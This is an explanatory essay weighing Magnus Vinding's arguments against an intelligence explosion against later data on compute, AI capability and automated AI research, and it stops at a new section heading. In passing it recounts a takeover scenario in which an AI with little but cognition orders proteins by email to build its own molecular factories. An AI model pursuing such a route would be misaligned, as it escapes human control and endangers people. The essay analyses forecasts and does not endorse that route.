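# Magnus Vinding's arguments against an intelligence explosion, and how they have fared

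## What an intelligence explosion is, and why Vinding doubts it

Magnus Vinding is a writer on ethics and a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, which looks for ways to prevent suffering, including vast suffering in the far future. Since the book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016), Vinding has argued that artificial intelligence is unlikely to suddenly become dominant by improving itself or to set off explosive economic growth.

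The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes Good's paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and remarks that many people have since questioned whether this is unquestionable.

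Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon restated the argument in 2012 as a feedback loop, and Vinding sets out to answer their version in *When Machines Improve Machines*. They argued that once programmers build an AI that is better than they are at designing AI, the AI has a reason to improve itself, because a more capable version will do better at whatever goal it has. Each time it does so, "it improves the intelligence that does the improving". Most inventions don't have this effect; a faster ship, for example, doesn't make the shipwright any smarter.

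Whether such a loop explodes depends on its returns. Yudkowsky measures these with k, a symbol from nuclear physics for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. Suppose each unit of improvement lets an AI find k more units. One initial unit then leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1. The process dies out after doubling the first gain if k is 0.5, or multiplying it by ten if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the process never stops. The length of each round matters too. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same k and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expects short rounds for AI, since a program can rewrite its own code or get more computers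 without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory, but Vinding thinks the rounds that matter depend on such factories.

Two other claims often accompany this one. The first is that there will be a local takeoff, or "FOOM", in which an intelligence explosion occurs inside one system or project, which then far outpaces the rest of the world. The second is that there will be a growth explosion, in which economic growth rises far above today's roughly 3 percent a year. Fast progress in AI doesn't automatically lead to either. The economist Robin Hanson has also modelled an economy that doubles within months even though no mind in it is smarter than a human.

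### Two meanings of intelligence

Vinding blames much of the confusion on the word "intelligence", and in 2022 he proposed splitting it into two concepts. Intelligence 1 means individual cognitive abilities, which is the everyday sense of the word and roughly what IQ tests measure. Intelligence 2 means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Intelligence 1 is part of Intelligence 2, but sending a spaceship to the moon also takes steel, fuel, launch pads and thousands of people who cooperate. Vinding had made the same point in 2017 with an example about lions, in which a competent head could do little on a body without arms or legs.

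Vinding's two pictures of progress, Model 1 and Model 2, differ in how much of Intelligence 2 consists of Intelligence 1. They mark the ends of a spectrum, and he does not offer them as anyone's exact view.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Intelligence 2 that Intelligence 1 makes up | Very large | Rather modest |
| Human cognition as a limit on growth | By far the main bottleneck | A significant bottleneck among many |
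| How machines overtake the human abilities that matter most for growth | Suddenly, perhaps in months or weeks | Gradually, over many decades or even centuries |
| The world in about 2040 | AI exceeds people in virtually all cognitive abilities, and the economy doubles in months or weeks | Technology advances roughly along existing trend lines |

The year is only an example; Vinding means "within a few decades". He places Good, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom near Model 1, and the software engineer Ramez Naam and the AI researcher François Chollet near Model 2. Hanson falls between the two because he expects explosive growth, but from a whole economy of AI systems. Vinding finds Model 2 much more plausible.

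In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding still sees a massive moral urgency in preventing horrific futures under AI control, and a roughly equal urgency in preventing them under human control. Under Model 2, less of the effort should go into the design of any single AI system and more into institutions, norms and values.

One reader objected that the split misdescribes the other side, because Yudkowsky already defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which is Intelligence 2. Vinding replied that he hadn't denied this in the post. He had claimed that people near Model 1 see so little distance between the two kinds of intelligence that they treat them as almost equivalent. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's scenarios begin with a superintelligent program that has hardly any influence on the world, which makes no sense if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.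 In a scenario from the 2013 paper, an AI that starts with little besides cognition emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, then uses the proteins to build its own molecular factories. The definitions therefore settle very little, because the disagreement is about how much a system with superb cognition and almost nothing else could achieve in a world that already has laboratories, factories and people who take orders by email.

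### Twenty thousand years with the same brain

Vinding's first evidence is historical. People today do not seem to have bigger or more advanced brains than people had 20,000 years ago, and some groups back then may have had brains 15 to 20 percent larger than today's average. Over the same period, humanity went from almost no economic growth to an industrial civilisation. Vinding reasons that if brains did not improve, the bottlenecks humanity overcame must have been mostly in tools and in the culture that passes on knowledge. Machines have also long helped to build better machines, as when Intel designs chips on computers that run on its earlier chips. In that sense, recursive self-improvement, a process whose products improve the process itself, is old and spread across the whole economy.

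Yudkowsky had drawn the opposite lesson from the same history. Humans gained from agriculture, science and computing, but could not use those gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite their mental algorithms. He argued that an AI could do all of that, so its growth should run well above the human curve. The logic seems right. The human brain stayed fixed over twenty thousand years of history, so changes in it cannot explain the growth that occurred. That history shows how far tools and culture can carry a fixed brain, but it gives almost no evidence of what a better one would add.

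The number of brains did grow enormously, and AI can be copied. Vinding replies that if a million times as many agents suddenly began working on better software, they would soon run short of hardware and energy, and the task would again become growing the entire economy.

Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply to another piece of evidence, in which cognition did improve. Computers have beaten people at arithmetic and memory since about 1950, yet world growth rates have fallen since the 1960s. Vinding concedes that this doesn't rule out versions of Model 1 in which growth takes off only when machines surpass people in particular skills, such as strategic planning or writing code. But Vinding doubts those versions, asking why these skills should make growth take off when superhuman calculation did not. The obvious reply is that planning and programming are a large part of designing better computers,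 whereas calculation was never what held people back.

### The chimpanzee analogy

People often compare the gap between advanced AI and humans to the gap between humans and chimpanzees, an analogy Vinding (2020) calls deceptive in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. Chimpanzees beat humans on working memory. Humans stand out because they can learn language, rely heavily on learning from others, and cooperate closely within their groups. These traits gave rise to two things that chimpanzees lack altogether: symbolic language, and with it concepts, mathematics and science, and technology that accumulates as each generation builds on the inventions of the last.

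Vinding describes both leaps as steps from zero to one, which can happen only once. Physicists already predict the motion of the planets to high accuracy. A superior mind could improve those predictions, but it could not repeat the step from having no physics to having some. Likewise, biology could gain the theory of natural selection only once. Both leaps also unfolded over thousands of years among people with much the same brains as ours, long after our ancestors parted from those of chimpanzees. Anyone who attributes the whole gap between humans and chimpanzees to a brain upgrade will therefore expect too much from a comparable upgrade inside one machine.

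This is persuasive as a correction to the popular story, but it leaves at least two ways for a large gap to open. A conversation between Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor prompted Vinding's 2017 reply. One of the two speakers suggested that a modest gain in intelligence had carried humans over a threshold beyond which culture could accumulate, and that AI might meet a similar threshold for self-improvement. Vinding answered that abilities lie along many axes and that a threshold on a single axis makes little sense. He may be right, but several abilities can come together in one creature, as they evidently did in humans.

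The second way needs no new kind of ability. A commenter on a similar argument imagined being awake for only one day a month while everyone else carried on as usual. After a few such days, the commenter would be hopelessly behind, though nobody had become smarter. If fast AI systems filled the world, they could put all of humanity in that position.

### Beginners, Carlsen and the perfect player

In the same essay, Vinding criticizes a second image, a scale of intelligence on which a rat scores 30, a chimpanzee 60, the village idiot 90 and Einstein 100, with AI soon hundreds of points higher. If people really are that close together, a machine that matches the least intelligent person will surpass the most intelligent almost at once. Vinding thinks the human range is far wider, and uses chess to test this.

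The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how they will score against each other. If the gap is d points, the weaker player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. A beginner starts at around 300. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882, the highest rating any human has held, and estimates put the best possible player at around 3600. Carlsen is therefore 2,582 points above the beginner and only 718 below the best possible player. He would score about as well against that player as someone rated 2164, an "Expert" in chess terms, would score against him. The village-idiot scale would instead place the beginner close to Carlsen and both of them far below the best possible player.

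The history of computer chess supports the same conclusion. Computers first beat human novices in the 1950s and first beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Going from novice to champion level took more than four decades and about a million times more computing power.

The 718-point gap is small compared with the distance from beginner to champion, but it is large enough to make a match one-sided. The formula gives Carlsen an expected score of about 1.6 points from a hundred games. (Vinding rounds the gap to 700 and puts the figure at around 1.5.) This matters to anyone worried about AI seizing power, because their concern is whether AI would win a contest with humans.

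Chess also has a limit on how well anyone can play. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so a player who no longer makes losing mistakes has nothing left to gain. Mathematics, engineering and politics have no known limit of that sort. Vinding acknowledges that chess is a limited game and doesn't represent the full picture. This caveat matters more for the short distance above Carlsen than for the long distance below him.

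### Mathematics as a second test

Mathematics is a harder test of the wide-range argument, because the range from schoolchild to great mathematician is vast and machines could not reach the top of it until very recently. In March 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the MATH benchmark, 12,500 problems from school competitions. The best language model they tried solved about 7 percent. A computer science doctoral student who was not especially fond of mathematics got 40 percent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90 percent. That is a wide range, and it fits what Vinding found in chess.

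AI systems progressed quickly from the MATH problems to olympiad problems. Google's Minerva model solved about half of the MATH problems in June 2022. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems performed at silver-medal level on that year's olympiad problems, after people translated them into a formal language. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level, solving five of the six problems in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

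Then, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the communities around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, have verified that it is correct. He also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. The proof came five years and eight months after the 7 percent score on school competition problems.

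In his announcement, quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Alpöge says he discovered the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. That phrase doesn't make clear how they divided the work. Because a professional mathematician was involved, we can't tell from this how Claude would have done with a less able partner or alone. This is weaker evidence than Kasparov's defeat, where the machine chose its own moves. But mathematicians working without AI had failed to solve this problem for more than 150 years, so the pair went beyond the best that humans had managed on their own.

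Mathematics took under six years, which is far longer than the weeks or months of Model 1 and far shorter than the "many decades or even centuries" of Model 2. That count starts when a model first got a few competition problems right, the nearest match to the starting point for chess, when a program first beat a novice. Measured this way, mathematics went about seven times faster than chess. A defender of Vinding could count from an earlier date, since machines were already out-calculating people by 1950. Mathematics would then have taken more than seventy years, but the starting point would be less comparable to the one used for chess.

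The range can still be wide, but the time needed to cross it also depends on the speed of progress, which the chess example leaves out. A millionfold rise in computing power over the four decades or so of computer chess is growth of roughly 40 percent a year. In recent years, developers have increased the computation used to train their largest models four- or fivefold annually, and at that pace a millionfold rise takes about nine years. To conclude that the crossing will be slow, Vinding therefore needs the further premise that progress is slow or soon will be, which limits on computing power and data could support.

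Mathematics may also give too favourable a picture of AI, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid, so a model can practise with perfect feedback. Yudkowsky, in the comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", and warns that this includes making better AI. If he is right, the fast crossings will come first in the very fields that matter for the feedback loop. Progress could be much slower in work with slow or disputed feedback, such as running a country or raising a child, and there the pace seen in chess may be the better guide.

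The proof also bears on the chimpanzee analogy. Vinding holds that no future intelligence will be as incomprehensible to us as human affairs are to chimpanzees. Yet Alpöge released the proof as computer code instead of an ordinary paper, and it would fill more than 250,000 pages. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes it as unreadable to humans. A much shorter version, of 76,000 lines, followed within days. People understand exactly what the proof establishes, and they wrote the rules a computer used to confirm it, neither of which a chimpanzee could do with human work. But few people, if any, could say why the proof works. Vinding is therefore right that people can understand it in general terms, but they can do so without following the argument.

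### Does scientific creativity need a conscious mind?

Vinding's book contains one more argument that, if correct, would limit what AI can do. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best humans at nearly everything, including scientific creativity and general wisdom, and leaves open whether it is conscious. Vinding argues in *Consciousness* that this question can't be left open, because an entity without experiences could not outperform the best humans in general wisdom or scientific creativity.

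The argument for the second half is that scientific creativity has to extend to all fields of knowledge, including the science of the conscious mind. That science depends on reports of what particular conscious states are like. An unconscious system has no such states to report, so it cannot contribute observations, let alone creative ideas, to the direct exploration of consciousness.

If every step of the argument holds, an unconscious system would be shut out of first-person research on consciousness, but nothing follows about number theory, chip design or chemistry. The Riemann proof cannot refute the argument, since nobody knows whether Claude has experiences. But if Claude has none, then a system without experiences has helped to do some of the most creative mathematics on record, and the claim is limited to the one field from which Vinding drew it. One reader who found the argument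 about the science of mind convincing still thought it probably much less relevant to the risks of AI. That seems fair, because Good's loop requires only that a machine can design a better machine, and it can do that without reporting what anything feels like.

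## Forecasts that AI progress would slow, and what Vinding revised

Vinding expects machines to take many decades to cross the range of human ability, which requires AI progress to be slow or to slow down soon. He has argued for this mainly in a June 2021 blog post and in an appendix to the 2022 essay on the two models of progress. He added the appendix in March 2023 and last changed it in September 2024. Enough time has passed to check most of what he wrote.

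### The 2021 claims about hardware

In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding predicted that Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, would end "within the next few years". Vinding also wrote that the growth of supercomputers had been slowing for years, and that the exponential growth between 2012 and 2018 in training compute, the number of calculations used to train an AI model, "does not appear to have continued after 2018" for the largest models. These claims mattered to the argument because Vinding thought that growth in hardware largely determines growth in software.

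The third claim is the easiest to test. By OpenAI's estimate, the compute of the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. That is growth of 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5-fold, a year. Small differences in the yearly rate add up to enormous ones over six years:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Growth over six years |
|---|---|
| 11.5-fold (the pace of 2012–2018) | More than 2.3 million-fold |
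| 5-fold | About 16,000-fold |
| 4.5-fold | About 8,300-fold |
| None | None |

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Its 90 percent range is four- to sixfold a year. The largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations.

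Training compute grew by a factor of 10^4, whereas the old pace would have produced growth of about 10^6.4, more than 200 times as much. Vinding was therefore right if he meant only that the old pace had ended, but wrong if he meant that growth had stopped. On a logarithmic scale, actual growth was somewhat nearer to the old pace than to a halt.

Vinding also doubted that anyone could keep paying for such growth. He pointed to the losses of the AI company DeepMind, which rose from $154 million in 2016 to $572 million in 2018. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A loss and a computing bill are different things, but at that rate Anthropic spends more in a week than DeepMind lost in all of 2018. Investors and customers proved willing to pay far more than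 the sums that had worried Vinding.

Vinding's claim about Moore's law is harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. In the appendix, Vinding had called a doubling every two years "an optimistic projection". But the period is short and the gains were uneven. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. AI developers are still getting gains from hardware, but this doesn't prove that Moore's law still holds, because performance per dollar can rise without smaller transistors.

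His evidence on supercomputers came from the Top500, a list of the world's fastest machines. The 500th machine fell behind its old exponential trend after 2010, and the fastest machine did so after about 2013. By 2021 all 500 machines together were slower than the old trend implied for the fastest one alone. The slowdown was real, but owners have to submit benchmark results to get a machine onto the list, and most private AI clusters are missing from it.

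Those clusters have grown much faster, and most of that growth doesn't appear in the Top500. Epoch AI reports that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, and that the record for the largest single AI data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The record was the equivalent of 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips that month and has since reached 1.5 million.

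### Cost, memory and data

By March 2023 Vinding was describing a gradual decline in the growth rate of the largest models, which he wrote had "seemingly" begun around 2018 and would continue. He gave cost, memory and training data as reasons, and thought each on its own made it likely that the relative growth of AI capabilities would slow "within the next few years". He allowed that progress could stay large in absolute terms while its percentage rate fell.

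On cost, Vinding relied on a 2022 calculation by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser. They extrapolated the average growth in compute from 2012 to 2020 and found that it could hardly last beyond 2026, because the compute would cost more than the GDP of the United States. For example, if compute grows 11.5-fold a year while the amount each dollar buys grows 1.49-fold, costs rise 7.7-fold a year, and a training run that first costs $1 million costs more than $200 billion six years later. Epoch AI estimates that actual training costs have been rising about 3.5-fold a year, which would turn the same $1 million into about $1.8 billion over six years.

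Lohn and Musser were right that the old pace could not last, but developers had already fallen below that pace by the time Vinding cited them, as he acknowledged in a footnote. Their calculation did not establish how long a slower but still very fast rise could continue, which was the question that mattered for the years after 2023.

The argument about memory concerns the "memory wall". Processors can only work on data that reaches them, and they have improved faster than the memory that supplies it. Vinding reported that the compute of large language models had been growing about 750-fold every two years, while memory capacity and bandwidth grew only 1.4- to 2-fold.

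The 750-fold figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the appendix, whose main point is that growth had been falling since 2018. It works out at about 27-fold a year, more than double the 2012–2018 pace. The two claims could both be true if language models started small and were catching up with the largest models of other kinds, but then the 750-fold rate would have been temporary and a poor measure of the strain on memory.

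Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth a year equals 25-fold every two years, which is far below 750-fold but still more than ten times the growth in memory that Vinding cited. Developers achieved this largely by using more chips at once, which Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists as probably the biggest driver of growth since 2018. Each extra chip adds its own memory but has to exchange data with the others, so the memory wall may well have made training more expensive, but it hasn't kept compute from growing faster than memory.

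On data, Vinding cited a 2022 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues that AI developers would be using practically all high-quality text "likely before 2026". The stock was then less than ten times the size of the largest training sets. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov expects natural text to run out around 2029. The date in the 2022 estimate now looks too early, though the stock is still finite.

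Developers have come to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for good answers. This requires problems with checkable solutions more than new text. Vinding had mentioned that AI might generate vast amounts of high-quality data on its own, and something close to that has happened in mathematics and programming.

### Why capability sped up

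The most important forecast in the appendix is about capability, and so far it has been wrong. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Its leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this kind of reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. Training compute kept growing at roughly the same rate, so something else must have caused the faster improvement.

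However, index points can't settle a claim about relative growth, because the scale has no natural zero, so a rise from 140 to 154 points does not make a model 10 percent more capable. The "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, avoids this problem. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

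METR (2026) found in its original data that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew roughly 3.3-fold a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Vinding expected relative progress to slow, but on this measure it has become about twice as fast.

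These numbers have limitations. Most of METR's tasks involve software. In the January 2026 version, METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. If the 27-hour figure were too high by the same factor, the true figure would be about 12 hours, and the doubling time since March 2025 would still be under six months. An error of that size would make the acceleration less certain, but it would not mean that progress had slowed.

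Capability can speed up when compute doesn't, partly because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes an estimate that algorithmic progress has the same effect as multiplying compute by about 3.5 each year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute itself, that is the equivalent of 17.5-fold growth a year. If compute growth dropped to 2.5-fold, the combined figure would still be almost ninefold, provided algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

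Vinding's case is strongest on that proviso. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and experiments need compute. In the 2025 paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. This is very close to Vinding's claim that hardware drives software.

The paper's evidence comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with about the same slope in both. This supports a link between compute and capability when the algorithms stay fixed. It is much weaker evidence about whether algorithms would stop improving if compute stopped growing. Vinding could be right about the link and still have made a bad forecast, because compute growth slowed less than he expected.

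Reinforcement learning is probably another part of the answer. At first it used little compute compared with the rest of training, so developers could scale it up far faster than their total budgets. OpenAI's charts for its o1 and o3 models show that it took a roughly 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute to raise scores on a mathematics competition from about 26 to 88 percent.

Models can also use more compute each time they answer a question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that reinforcement learning pays off mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Ord estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more compute at the time of use. The gain would then cost money every time someone runs the model, whereas a developer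 pays for training only once. Epoch AI answers that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, and that the data behind Ord's ratio are limited. It also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold.

Some of this may be a one-time gain. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training, it can't grow much faster than total compute. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, this would probably bring the tenfold yearly growth back down in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure does not yet show this slowdown.

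### The slowdown that may still come

Vinding may have predicted a slowdown too early. If spending rises 3.5-fold a year and chips provide 1.49 times as much compute per dollar, compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth comes from spending more money. Vinding pointed to this dependence on spending as a weakness, and it has become more visible as the sums have grown. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026.

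Developers can't keep lengthening training runs for much longer either. Epoch AI estimates that the time spent training a leading model has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute will fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster.

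They would be competing for a supply that grows more slowly than that. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The leading companies can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it, since most AI compute probably still goes to others. Epoch AI expects they may take a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend on total chip production, and to keep up the present pace, the industry would have to speed up an expansion that already costs nearly $1 trillion a year. Nesov thinks funding can't sustain the pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. After that, he estimates, it would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in compute.

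These forecasts rest on much the same reasoning as Vinding's appendix, so their dates deserve some suspicion. Limits on money and text are real, but people have repeatedly underestimated how far away those limits are. The newer forecasts do have the advantage of starting from recent growth rates rather than from an average that includes the much faster growth before 2018.

### What Vinding has changed

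Vinding made his most substantial revision without announcing it. In 2021 he wrote that the growth in training compute did not appear to have continued after 2018. In the 2023 appendix he wrote that its growth rate had been gradually declining since then. The second statement fits the later data much better, but he kept the conclusion that AI progress would soon slow.

Vinding last changed the appendix in September 2024, and the current e-book edition of *Reflections on Intelligence* came out on 29 September 2024, following an edition in 2020. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, which he labels as an excerpt from the 2016/2024 book, he still cites recent hardware trends as a reason to doubt a growth explosion. OpenAI's first reasoning models also date from September 2024. Vinding therefore finished the appendix and the book just as the faster trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index was beginning,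 and could have seen almost none of it.

*A Contra AI FOOM Reading List* (Vinding, 2017; last updated November 2023) collects sceptical writing about a sudden takeoff by one AI system, but doesn't change his forecasts. Vinding doesn't endorse everything on the list, and says the psychologist Steven Pinker has made "some bad arguments" that make such scepticism look ignorant.

In *Thoughts on AI pause* (6 June 2024), Vinding doubts that any realistic pause in AI development would clearly do good and thinks most advocates of a pause are overconfident, though he doesn't oppose campaigning for one. His main reason, that other work seems more promising, doesn't depend on AI progress slowing.

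In January 2025, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vinding asked whether the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was already better than OpenAI's o3 at the same computing cost per answer. He made no new forecast in that post. His later posts there, up to May 2026, are about how to reduce suffering when the long-term effects of our actions are uncertain, and about his book *Compassionate Purpose*. A search of his blog and forum profile turned up no statement from 2025 or 2026 that revises the slowdown forecasts, though he may have made one elsewhere.

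## Whether AI that improves AI would race ahead

Vinding expected AI progress to slow and it sped up, but he has other arguments against an intelligence explosion. He argues that AI working on AI would not race ahead, because progress requires many things besides better software. Separately, he argues that if AI did grow very fast, the growth would spread over many systems instead of staying inside one.

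### A loop that already runs

*When Machines Improve Machines* starts from the premise that tools already build better tools. Vinding takes the example of Intel from Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described the company as a self-improving superintelligence. Faster chips let Intel run more detailed simulations and let its design software do more of the work of the hundreds of people behind each chip. Yet Intel never pulled far ahead of the rest of the economy. Naam observed that both Intel and Google grew more slowly in percentage terms as they got larger, and concluded that forces that slow growth tend to appear alongside those that speed it up.

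Intel's example shows that a feedback loop need not explode, but it is a weaker guide to AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain why in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper whose many co-authors include staff of Anthropic and OpenAI. Better chips helped Intel's engineers without replacing them, whereas AI could replace researchers in a growing share of tasks, so each advance would speed up more of the work. Each round of improvement is also shorter, as Yudkowsky expected, because a developer can start using a better model to build its successor almost immediately.

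### Copies of the best researchers

Vinding's next premise is that human programmers are not clearly the main bottleneck. He defended it at length against Lukas Gloor, whose conversation with Tobias Baumann had prompted Vinding's 2017 reply. In *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Gloor imagines software copies of the most productive AI scientists' brains, running fast enough to do years of research in weeks or days. He thinks AI could go from below human intelligence to vastly above it in well under a year, but he calls the arguments for this speculative and also considers a takeoff over years or decades plausible.

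Vinding answered paragraph by paragraph in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He asks how much sooner the hardware behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would have been ready if a team of such copies had worked on it. Somebody would still have had to mine, ship and assemble the materials, so he doubts the work would have gone anywhere near twice as fast. More researcher hours would also add little when computers are already running simulations at full capacity while the researchers sleep or eat lunch, as they often do. And the copies would need computers, which engineers already use for simulations and design work.

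This is convincing about hardware, but Gloor's scenario also includes better software on existing hardware. Vinding replies that modern machine learning mostly consists of decades-old ideas that only became practical with faster computers. That understates what software has added since. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 within seven years. But researchers found those algorithms while their computing power was growing fast, so we can't tell from this figure how far they would have got without that growth.

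### What a bottleneck does to speed

A simple formula, not Vinding's, shows why bottlenecks matter. Suppose some tasks take up a share s of a research project's time, and AI makes them f times faster but leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then goes 1/((1 − s) + s/f) times as fast. If AI does those tasks instantly, the speed-up is 1/(1 − s), and no further improvement in AI can raise it.

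| Share of research time that AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 80 percent | 3.6-fold | 5-fold |
| 99 percent | 9.2-fold | 100-fold |

Vinding's third premise is that a million times as many software agents would soon run short of hardware and energy. In the formula, if a fifth of research time is spent waiting for computers, even a million instant programmers can't make research more than five times as fast. But that limit rises steeply as the share of work left to automate nears zero, so automating the last few tasks matters far more than automating the first ones. Researchers with almost unlimited help could also spend less time waiting, by planning their experiments better and running fewer or smaller ones. The studies of a software explosion disagree mainly about how much waiting this could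 avoid.

### Would scarce compute stop a software explosion?

In a software-only explosion, AI keeps finding better algorithms while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to estimate whether this could happen by using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more thinking can make up for scarce compute. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a fixed stock of chips. If it is below 1, the pace of research has a ceiling however many researchers join. If it is near 0, extra researchers alone add almost nothing, because research uses thinking and compute in fixed proportions.

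In their baseline model, compute and researchers are strong substitutes, which would allow an explosion. Their second model assumes that experiments at the scale of the leading models need more and more compute. In that model σ is about 0, which would not allow an explosion. The answer therefore depends on one assumption, and the data on research compute and wages are too limited to decide between the two models. Chan and colleagues report arguments on both sides. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small experiments.

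Other estimates leave out the compute problem and concern whether new ideas become too hard to find. Chan and colleagues model software quality A, roughly what a developer can get out of a given amount of compute, with the equation dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ. E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and progress accelerates when r = λ/β is above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that r is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research.

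With their average estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. But for two of the three areas, the 90 percent range for r extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The data also come from years of rapid growth in compute, so some of the gains attributed to algorithms may have come from hardware. The calculation leaves out Vinding's bottleneck, so the 17-month result can't be evidence that the bottleneck is absent.

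*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, makes a broader argument with the same gap. It estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. It argues that once the two totals are similar in size, research effort would surge enough to fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Vinding would object that this counts the thinking needed for a century of progress but not the mines, factories and experiments.

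Tom Davidson of Forethought and three colleagues have since modelled research on hardware and software together. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, automating both fast enough could in principle set off an intelligence explosion even if some tasks resist automation. This answers Vinding's claim that hardware must stop the process, but only in theory, because nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will hold back the rest. Newer models don't fill this gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers and by design leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

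### What AI has done for AI research so far

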